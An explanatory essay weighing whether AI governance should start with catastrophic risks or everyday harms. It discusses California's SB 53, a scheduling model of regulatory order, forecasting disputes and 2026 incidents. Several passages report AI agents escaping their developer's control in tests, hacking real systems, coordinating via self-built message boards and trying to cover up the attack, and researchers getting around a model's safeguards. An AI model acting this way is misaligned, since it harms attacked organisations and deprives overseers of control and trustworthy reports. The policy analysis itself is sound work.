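# Should AI governance begin with catastrophic risks or with everyday harms?

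## What is the dispute about?

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence through laws, regulators, technical standards and safety tests. No government can do all of this at once, because legislatures have limited time for debate and few officials understand both the technology and the law, so people disagree about what should come first. Some would start with rare disasters that could kill many people, while others would start with the harm AI already does in hiring, lending, policing, schools and conversations with chatbots.

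Two invented cases illustrate how different the work of governing everyday harms is from that of governing catastrophic risks. In the first, a woman applies for a warehouse job and a screening program rejects her. The program learned from the company's past hires, who were mostly men, and it passes 30 of every 100 men but only 15 of every 100 women with similar records. In the second, attackers use a powerful AI model to find flaws in an electricity company's software and help write an attack, then cut off power to a whole region for a week in winter.

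In the hiring case, a regulator acts after the hiring decisions are made and relies on statistics. It has to learn that the employer used the program, which the applicant may not know. It then has to get the records, compare the pass rates of men and women, and ask whether anything about the job justifies the gap. If nothing does, it can order the company to fix the program and compensate the rejected applicants. Evidence is plentiful because the program makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. Many countries also already have a discrimination law to apply.

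Compensation does little for people who died in a blackout, so in the grid case most of the useful work comes before any harm occurs. A regulator would have to test the model's hacking ability before release, judge whether the developer's safeguards hold, check that nobody can steal the model, and warn the electricity companies whose software has the flaws. It would need access to unreleased models and staff who know how to break into networks. With few past disasters to count, it would rely on tests and expert judgement. An office staffed for one of these jobs could not immediately take up the other.

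### The two categories and the gap between them

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a rare event that kills or injures many people or does damage on a very large scale. Human extinction is the extreme case, and much of the public argument is about it, but the winter blackout also counts. An everyday harm is damage that AI in ordinary use does now to identifiable people, such as a biased hiring decision, a fraud or a chatbot that harms a child. "Everyday" refers to the setting, and the harm can be as serious as a death.

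Catastrophic risks and everyday harms are not exact opposites, because the first are defined by their size and the second by when and where they occur. Some harms fit neither category well, which becomes a clear problem when legislators have to write a definition. The best-known attempt is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a law on the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, and SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations.

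SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Size alone does not satisfy the definition. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
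- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This wording may not cover the blackout case. The attackers choose the target and direct the model, so there is human supervision, and the cyberattack clause seems not to apply however many people die. If the same group had asked the model for expert help with a nerve agent, their supervision would have made no difference. These invented examples show other harms that are excluded for different reasons.

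| Harm | Why it seems to fall outside SB 53's definition |
|---|---|
| Swindlers use a model to cheat 100,000 people of $15,000 each, $1.5 billion in all | The loss comes from many incidents, and people direct the fraud |
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in the course of a year | Each death is a separate incident |
| A hospital's dosing program injures 80 patients in one night | The program is far too small to be a frontier model |
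| An AI system that has escaped its developer's control causes an accident that kills 40 people | The number of deaths is too low |
| AI puts a large part of a region's workforce out of a job | Nobody dies, and there is no single incident |

The bill's drafters chose the number 50; an earlier version set it at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The "single incident" requirement could also change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress released in 2026. The federal draft keeps much the same idea of catastrophic risk but doesn't require a single incident, so losses that build up across many small events might count if they met the draft's other conditions.

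### The quarrel of 2023 and its return

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of humans losing control of their civilization.

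Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter. Their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had examined the costs and biases of large language models. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future systems and ignored harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the taking of data on a vast scale. They wanted rules that would force companies to be transparent about their systems and accountable for them.

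Then, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work helped make modern AI possible. The statement proposed no laws and did not mention bias, fraud or working conditions.

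The dispute resumed in September 2026, this time after a series of real incidents. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in late July that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A month later, outside investigators brought in by OpenAI found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had used message boards they built for themselves to plan the attack and attempts to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own agents, and Meta disclosed one.

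Incidents like these don't fit neatly into either category. A break-in that kills nobody and costs well under a billion dollars is not a catastrophe, and it is hardly an everyday harm either. But evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53, so the episode may be evidence that a catastrophic risk exists.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, a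 personal estimate that isn't based on any record of similar events.

The answers came quickly and from several directions:

- Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that people at the companies sincerely hold these fears, but rejected the forecast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argued that a decade of such warnings had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful.
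- Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who believe the extinction story blindly will miss risks such as economic or social upheaval.
- The science writer Philip Ball was blunter. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, held that working in the industry makes a person a less reliable commentator on it.
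- Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as a claim on investment. A week later Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), wrote that there was no need to wait for a catastrophe when the havoc was already visible.

Gebru, who had signed the 2023 reply, called the extinction claims overblown in an October 1 interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She believes the companies advertise their systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws.

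Several of these writers rely on what researchers call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe reduce concern about everyday harms, or action on them. A reader can accept every example of present damage and still doubt that the warnings have this effect. Marcus's version has the same problem. Investors put a lot of money into AI companies while the warnings multiplied, but they might have done so anyway, given how fast the products improved. Futrelle, writing for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, took the other side, telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation, so the division does not follow party lines neatly.

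### Why people argue past one another

Part of the confusion comes from the labels. Researchers used to sort AI problems into "near-term" and "long-term", and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that this pair of words bundles at least four separate distinctions. They name them as follows:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from AI systems of the present kind or from much more advanced ones?
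- Impacts: do the effects on society arrive at once or far in the future?
- Certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher consider harms of every size or give priority to very large ones?

All four are matters of degree, and a case can rank high on one and low on another. A biased screening program is a present system with immediate effects, but Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustice from today's algorithms could also leave inequalities that last for generations or are never reversed. Research on this subject covers both near-term technology and long-term consequences, so people who think in two camps tend to overlook it. The blackout case has shifted since 2020, when a model that could help attack a grid looked distant and speculative. After the break-ins of 2026, such a model looks much less so, though the harm would be as extreme as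 before.

Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the damage done by the labels with an exchange from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed that it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything. They suspect that much of the wider split comes from a tension between certainty and extremity, since the largest harms are often the least well understood and people who insist on solid evidence will usually end up working on smaller ones. Moral views matter too, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim than people not yet born.

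They cite a handful of published definitions, which is enough to show that the confusion exists but not how common it is. They were also writing about research, where one group can study bias while another studies loss of control. A legislature with room for only one AI bill this year still has to choose between such problems, however clearly its members define their terms.

The words "begin with" are a second source of confusion, because they may refer to what gets public attention, what the first law covers, or what a government's first AI agency is built to do. Attention can far outpace legislation, as it did in September 2026. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's posts, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. House leaders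 showed little urgency, and the bill they planned to bring to a vote the following week dealt with data centers. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of safety standards, but Goodman notes that these were voluntary.

A government can also pass a law on catastrophic risk without creating an agency for it, as California did with SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which already dealt with earthquakes and wildfires.

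Separating these meanings removes some of the disagreement. Marcus complains mostly about attention and the money that follows it, while Gebru wants courts and regulators to use the laws they already have. A person could agree with both and still want the first new agency to test models for hacking skill, because labor and consumer agencies already exist and there are few model testers. Someone else could be very worried about extinction and still think a chatbot law should pass first because it has enough votes.

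### How the first regime affects the second

A regime is a set of rules and the body that enforces them. Its build time is the number of years from proposal to working enforcement. SB 53 was quick by this measure. It was proposed in January 2025 and enacted that September, and its first public summary of incidents is due from January 2027. Many regimes take longer, which makes the order in which they are built matter more, because the first regime can help or hinder the next in the meantime.

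Carry-over is the staff, legal powers, data or precedent from the first regime that the second can use. The fire brigade already has a station, radios and a crew awake at night, so an ambulance service can move in at little cost. In AI, a channel for reporting dangerous incidents could later take reports of ordinary ones. California's channel is open to the public as well as to developers, but only for critical safety incidents.

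Crowding out happens when one aim delays or sets back another by taking its attention, money, staff or legal room. For example, a town might buy a ladder truck and have no money left for an ambulance until the year after next. Congress is short of time. Solender reported that when the alarm broke out in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat thought it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do it for them. In the United States, federal law can also reduce states' legal room by overriding their laws, which is called preemption. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

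Scope creep is the expansion of a regulator's work beyond its original purpose, whether or not anyone welcomes it. Most residents are glad when firefighters start attending car crashes and heart attacks, but they may be less glad if the crew also starts inspecting shop signs and arrives late at a fire. California's Office of Emergency Services has already expanded its work this way by taking on AI.

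Lock-in is the persistence of an early rule, definition or method after it has stopped fitting the problem, because it is hard to change. Suppose the town's first hydrants have an unusual screw thread. Every neighboring town later adopts a different one, but replacing the hydrants would be expensive, so the old thread stays and visiting crews cannot connect their hoses. A threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated in the same way if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year from 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated number would stay in force until the Legislature acted.

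## What would make one order better than the other?

Suppose a government can build only one AI regime at a time. The harm that the second regime is meant to prevent will then go on for longer. A small model helps show what the choice of order depends on. Its numbers are made up for illustration and are not a forecast.

### The model

Until the government has a regime for catastrophic risk, that risk causes an expected loss of c a year, which is the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. Everyday harm causes a loss of e a year until it has its own regime. The catastrophe regime takes C years to build, and the everyday regime takes E years. Each regime completely ends the harm it covers on the day it starts work.

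If the catastrophe regime comes first, catastrophic risk lasts C years and everyday harm lasts C + E years. If the everyday regime comes first, everyday harm lasts E years and catastrophic risk lasts C + E. The total costs are:

- catastrophe first: cC + e(C + E)
- everyday first: eE + c(C + E)

Both totals contain cC + eE, because each harm continues at least while the government builds the regime against it. They differ only in the harm done by the problem that has to wait. Catastrophe first adds eC, the everyday harm done while the government builds the catastrophe regime, and everyday first adds cE. So catastrophe should go first when cE is greater than eC. Dividing both sides by CE turns this into c/C greater than e/E, which means the government should start with the regime that removes more yearly harm for each year of building.

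This is Smith's rule, a basic result in scheduling theory named after Wayne Smith, who published it in *Various optimizers for single-stage production* (1956). *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) gives a short proof for any number of jobs. If a job with a lower ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them lowers the weighted sum of finishing times without changing when any other job finishes. A list that is out of ratio order therefore never has the lowest possible sum.

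Common advice on ranking risks leaves out build time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international standard ISO 31000 advises managers to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Here that would mean comparing c with e and ignoring C and E, which can give the wrong order.

### Worked numbers

Suppose one unit of harm is as bad as one death. A 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that causes 10,000 units of harm gives c = 20. Suppose also that e = 8 and that the catastrophe regime takes four years unless something shortens it.

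| Case | Catastrophe first | Everyday first | Cheaper order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The everyday regime takes 1 year | 80 + 40 = 120 | 8 + 100 = 108 | Everyday |
| The everyday regime takes 3 years | 80 + 56 = 136 | 24 + 140 = 164 | Catastrophe |
| 3 years, with carry-over: going everyday first halves C to 2 | 136 | 24 + 100 = 124 | Everyday |
| 3 years, with crowding out: going catastrophe first doubles E to 6 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 164 | Catastrophe, just |

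In the first case, catastrophic risks cause two and a half times as much harm per year as everyday harms, but it is still better to begin with everyday harms. Delaying the catastrophe regime by one year adds 20 units of harm, while delaying the everyday regime by four years would add 32. The two orders would add equal harm if the everyday regime took 1.6 years to build.

Smith's rule no longer settles the order once there is carry-over or crowding out, because both break Lenstra and Shmoys's assumption that a job takes equally long wherever it comes in the order. With two regimes, the comparison is still easy. If building the everyday regime first saves s years on the catastrophe regime, and building the catastrophe regime first adds d years to the everyday one, then catastrophe should go first when c(E − s) is greater than e(C + d).

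If s is as large as E, the left side is zero and starting with everyday harms is better, however large c is. Suppose the everyday regime takes one year to set up and cuts the time needed for the catastrophe regime from four years to two. The catastrophe regime then starts work after three years instead of four, so even someone who cared only about catastrophe should want the everyday regime first.

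### What the model leaves out

The yearly catastrophic risk may rise. With C at 4 and E at 3, putting the everyday regime first leaves people exposed to catastrophic risk in years five to seven, so the choice depends on the risk in those years. Suppose c is 5 in the first year and grows by 5 every year. The risk in years five to seven then adds up to 90, which is more than the 32 for everyday harms and favors putting the catastrophic regime first. Using the first-year figure throughout would give only 15 and wrongly favor the everyday regime.

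In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if it is rapid. Spread over the years, that is a yearly chance of very roughly 0.02% until 2030 and 0.05% after that with slow progress, and about 0.2% throughout with rapid progress. So c could jump if progress turned out faster than a government had assumed. Everyday harm can also grow. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, though not all of that crime involves AI.

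A catastrophe could also cause extinction, which would leave nobody for the second regime to protect, so a fixed loss of 10,000 is the wrong measure for it. If the loss includes everyone who might have lived later, c becomes so large that catastrophe goes first under almost any build times, unless s is at least E. How much those people should count is a moral question.

Real regimes only partly work, so c and e should stand for the harm that a regime would remove. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%, so the model should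 count only the reduction of 0.85 percentage points.

The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed were less hopeful. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities over five years at 21.5%, and at 12% even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

The model also does not allow for building both regimes in parallel. In the three-year case, two separate teams that did not slow each other down would cut the total to 104, less than under either order. How a single agency should divide its effort is a separate question.

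### Can anyone estimate c?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters cannot justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a skeptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

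That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. A high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not narrow the range. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe present technology, not the future systems people fear.

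Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is little evidence of accuracy about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would badly overstate a one-in-a-million risk, yet under one standard scoring method it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess expressed as a percentage does not provide one.

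Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare events are useful and can help policymakers. Among other things, she argued that forecasts show who is consistently right about AI progress. But people who are right about AI progress may not be right about extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risk.

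The objection is therefore convincing for extinction, but weaker for smaller catastrophes. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Analysts can also break some of these risks into steps and argue about each one. For epidemics started by lone attackers, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, multiplied the number of people with the skills, the share who would try, the share of attempts that would cause an epidemic and the likely deaths. Righetti estimated that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI became good at coaching attackers in laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards. The 90% range around the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000,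 so large disagreements remain, though the method makes them easier to see.

A rough estimate of c may be enough, because the choice depends only on whether c is above or below a threshold. Without carry-over or crowding out, starting with catastrophic risks is better in the three-year case whenever c is above 10.7, about half the value in the example. In the one-year case, c has to be above 32.

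There is also a limit to the damage from a bad guess. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) proved in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if jobs take between one and α times as long as predicted, following Smith's rule gives a total at most √α times the best possible. An exercise in Lenstra and Shmoys asks readers to show that durations and yearly costs can be swapped, so the same limit applies to a misjudged c. If c is wrong by a factor of 100, the total can be at most ten times the best possible. That is not very reassuring, but the loss is often smaller. In the three-year case, if c is really 0.2 but the government believes it is 20 and builds the catastrophe regime first, the total is 56.8 instead of 25.4.

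Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. An everyday regime that greatly speeds up the catastrophe regime fits this advice well. Where no such regime is available, the requirement to help even if the risk is negligible is one-sided, because c could also turn out to be high and a sensible policy has to do tolerably well then too.

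### Is unfairness just another cost?

The model adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. The employer wronged the woman whom the screening program rejected. On one view, an official cannot answer her by saying that the delay lowers expected deaths somewhere else, because her claim is to equal treatment and is no weaker when c is large. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and people subject to AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. It is hard to justify making these people wait in order to lower total harm when they had no part in choosing that goal.

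Some of this conflict is avoidable, because a government that already has a discrimination law can enforce it while building other protections. The conflict remains for protections that still need a new regulatory regime.

The people who would die in a winter blackout have claims too. Nobody can name them yet, but most are alive today, and some also suffer from everyday harms. If no gain elsewhere could outweigh a present victim's claim, the state could not spend on flood defenses while any employer discriminated, which few people would accept.

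The model could instead represent fairness as extra weight on everyday harm. In the three-year case, starting with everyday harms becomes the better order once each unit of everyday harm counts for nearly twice as much as a unit of catastrophic risk. People who hold the objection may reply that this still trades everyday harm against catastrophic risk. They could prefer a limit on waiting, such as a promise that the everyday regime will be working within five years. Starting with catastrophic risks would break that promise, because the everyday regime would take seven years to arrive. Keeping the promise raises the total by 28 units, from 136 to 164, and the government would have to defend that increase to the people who bear the added risk.

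### What evidence can inform

Evidence will not settle how to weigh a present victim against a future one, and it can narrow the range for c only a little. Build times are easier to study because there are records of when laws passed and agencies opened. There is also evidence of carry-over and crowding out in staff transfers, budgets, borrowed legal powers and bills that failed while legislators worked on something else. These effects are harder to measure, since nobody can observe how long the second regime would have taken without the first.

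Carry-over and crowding out may not have to be large to change which order is better. In the three-year case, carry-over does so once it saves more than 1.4 of the catastrophe regime's four years. Crowding out has to add more than 3.5 years to the everyday regime, because in this example a year of everyday harm counts for less than half as much as a year of catastrophic risk.

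## Why start with catastrophic risks?

A high estimate of c is the obvious reason to start with catastrophic risks, but supporters also have arguments that don't depend on agreeing on its value. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which 25 scholars first circulated in 2023, made several of them. It warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. It called on governments to build expert institutions at once and to concentrate their scrutiny on the few most powerful systems. It also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

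They wrote that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms were already evident, and that dealing with both present and emerging risks was "not a question of either/or". People who want governance to start with catastrophic risks must also assume that the government cannot do everything at once.

By February 2026, the scientific position was more cautious about present systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which recommended no policies. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The technology news site TechInformed highlighted their finding that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people.

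They also described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Their evidence stopped at December 2025, and parts of it quickly went out of date.

### What changed in 2026

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Anthropic did not release it to the public,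 but gave more than 50 organizations access so that they could start repairing important software before attackers had similar tools.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the alarm was largely justified. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he told readers to prepare for a world in which exploits for unknown flaws are cheap and many attackers can do far more than their own skills would allow.

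This makes the winter blackout easier to imagine, because the attackers would no longer need to be expert hackers. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack on a grid, and the same model also helps the people who repair software. Maintainers had already fixed all the flaws Anthropic described in detail. Mythos is a good reason to raise an estimate of c for cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

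The incidents with AI agents bear more directly on control. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that Mythos 5, a later version, and an unreleased research model had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models could reach those systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such a mistake would not explain why the agents in the OpenAI episode planned their attack together and tried to hide it.

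These break-ins are strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long attack by themselves. None seems to meet the February definition of loss of control, though, because the companies were able to investigate and report what happened. The break-ins also began in tests, some designed to bring out hacking skill, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use. They also don't show how much damage a worse incident would cause.

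### Damage that nobody can undo

One argument for starting with catastrophic risks is that a government should guard first against mistakes it cannot correct afterwards. An employer can later hire an applicant it rejected and pay her lost wages, and a bank can refund stolen savings, but nobody can do anything comparable for people killed in a catastrophe or for a society that has permanently lost control of its AI systems.

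In the scheduling model, compensation can change which order is better. In the case with a one-year everyday regime, starting with everyday harms led to less total harm, 108 against 120. If compensation eventually makes good half of all everyday harm and none of the catastrophic kind, e falls from 8 to 4. The total uncompensated harm is then 100 when governance starts with catastrophic risks and 104 when it starts with everyday harms.

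Some decisions about AI are irreversible too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If a regulator acts a year after a dangerous open-weight model is released, it can no longer withdraw the model.

However, some everyday harms are also irreversible, and some catastrophes may be largely reversible. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is as permanent as a death in a blackout. Property damage of $1 billion can count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but insurers may be able to pay for much of it. The argument therefore supports giving priority to permanent harm of any size.

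Compensation in the worked example also depends on a court or agency eventually finding the employer and making it pay. If governance starts with catastrophic risks, the regime for everyday harms won't exist for another five years, so the applicant's loss is reversible only if older laws already protect her in practice.

Precaution can also do permanent damage. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of nuclear power. They believe that excessive regulation kept clean electricity off the market and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison is contestable, but a rule that delayed a useful medical AI system could also lead to deaths.

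### Expertise takes years to build

A government might accept that some disasters are permanent and still wait until the danger was plain. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this would be too late. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay on the Great American AI Act, sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
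2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do this work. It has far more staff, expertise and money than any state, and only it can realistically take on complex national security projects.
4. Nobody can build the capacity for such regulation in days or even months.
5. Congress should therefore start building it as soon as possible.

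The first two steps are modest claims, qualified by "may". To support the third, Bullock compares the state laws. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls barebones, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

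The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure testing and draft legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. This complaint is bipartisan. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that the government missed foreseeable trends, such as AI's growing demand for energy, because it lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to anticipate them.

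Bullock's main example is what happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released it on June 9 as a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards strong enough for general use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted both models under export-control law, barring access by any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore had to shut off both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the danger.

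Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Meanwhile, OpenAI was facing a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

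If Anthropic's tests are right, the episode is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. Bullock takes no side on whether the order was wise, and his point holds either way. A government with good testers and a settled procedure could have checked the Amazon report against other models before cutting off hundreds of millions of users. But Anthropic says that US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so part of the failure may lie in how the government used the expertise it already had.

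Under Smith's rule, a long build time counts against going first, so the argument also needs a reason to start early. A growing danger would be one, as in the earlier example of a risk that rose every year. Bullock's first step therefore has to be read as the claim that AI may become much more dangerous at about the time when a regime begun today would be ready.

Winter and Bullock expect rapid change and think institutions are bad at recognizing exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. But they also think governments are bad at predicting technology in general. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They propose hiring staff and collecting information now, but holding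 back on restrictive rules until the need for them is clearer.

Two objections to this plan seem strong. One is that an agency may misuse powers it holds in reserve. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) compares this to handing the government a hammer and promising that it will not start imagining nails, and he admits that he cannot rule out abuse. Officials made the June order without any purpose-built power, which suggests that they may be quick to use the powers they have.

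The other objection is that work on catastrophic risks could crowd out work on everyday harms. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, and they regard harm to innovation as the only downside that really matters. A government that took this advice literally would have little political capital left to address everyday harms from AI in hiring, credit or chatbots. Their modest proposals need far less. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart, CAISI, so even a large increase for CAISI would be a small item in the federal budget.

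### The gap in the law

Laws on discrimination, fraud and defective products already apply to many everyday harms, but no older agency has the job of testing a frontier model before its release. Those who would start with catastrophic risks argue that if legislators have time for only one new statute, they should write it where no law exists.

Winter and Bullock think that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos to the public without any warning. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 in 2026, it had to stretch powers designed for other things. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order's two legal bases: a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such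 as China and Russia.

Both fit poorly. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Nobody had previously used the rule on military intelligence to require a license for every foreign person in the world. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

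The gap also affects people inside the companies. Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report crimes or other violations, but a dangerous model may not involve any. SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but only when they are made by employees whose job is to assess or manage it. Winter and Bullock note that American railroad workers have broader protection because a federal law covers reports of any hazardous safety condition.

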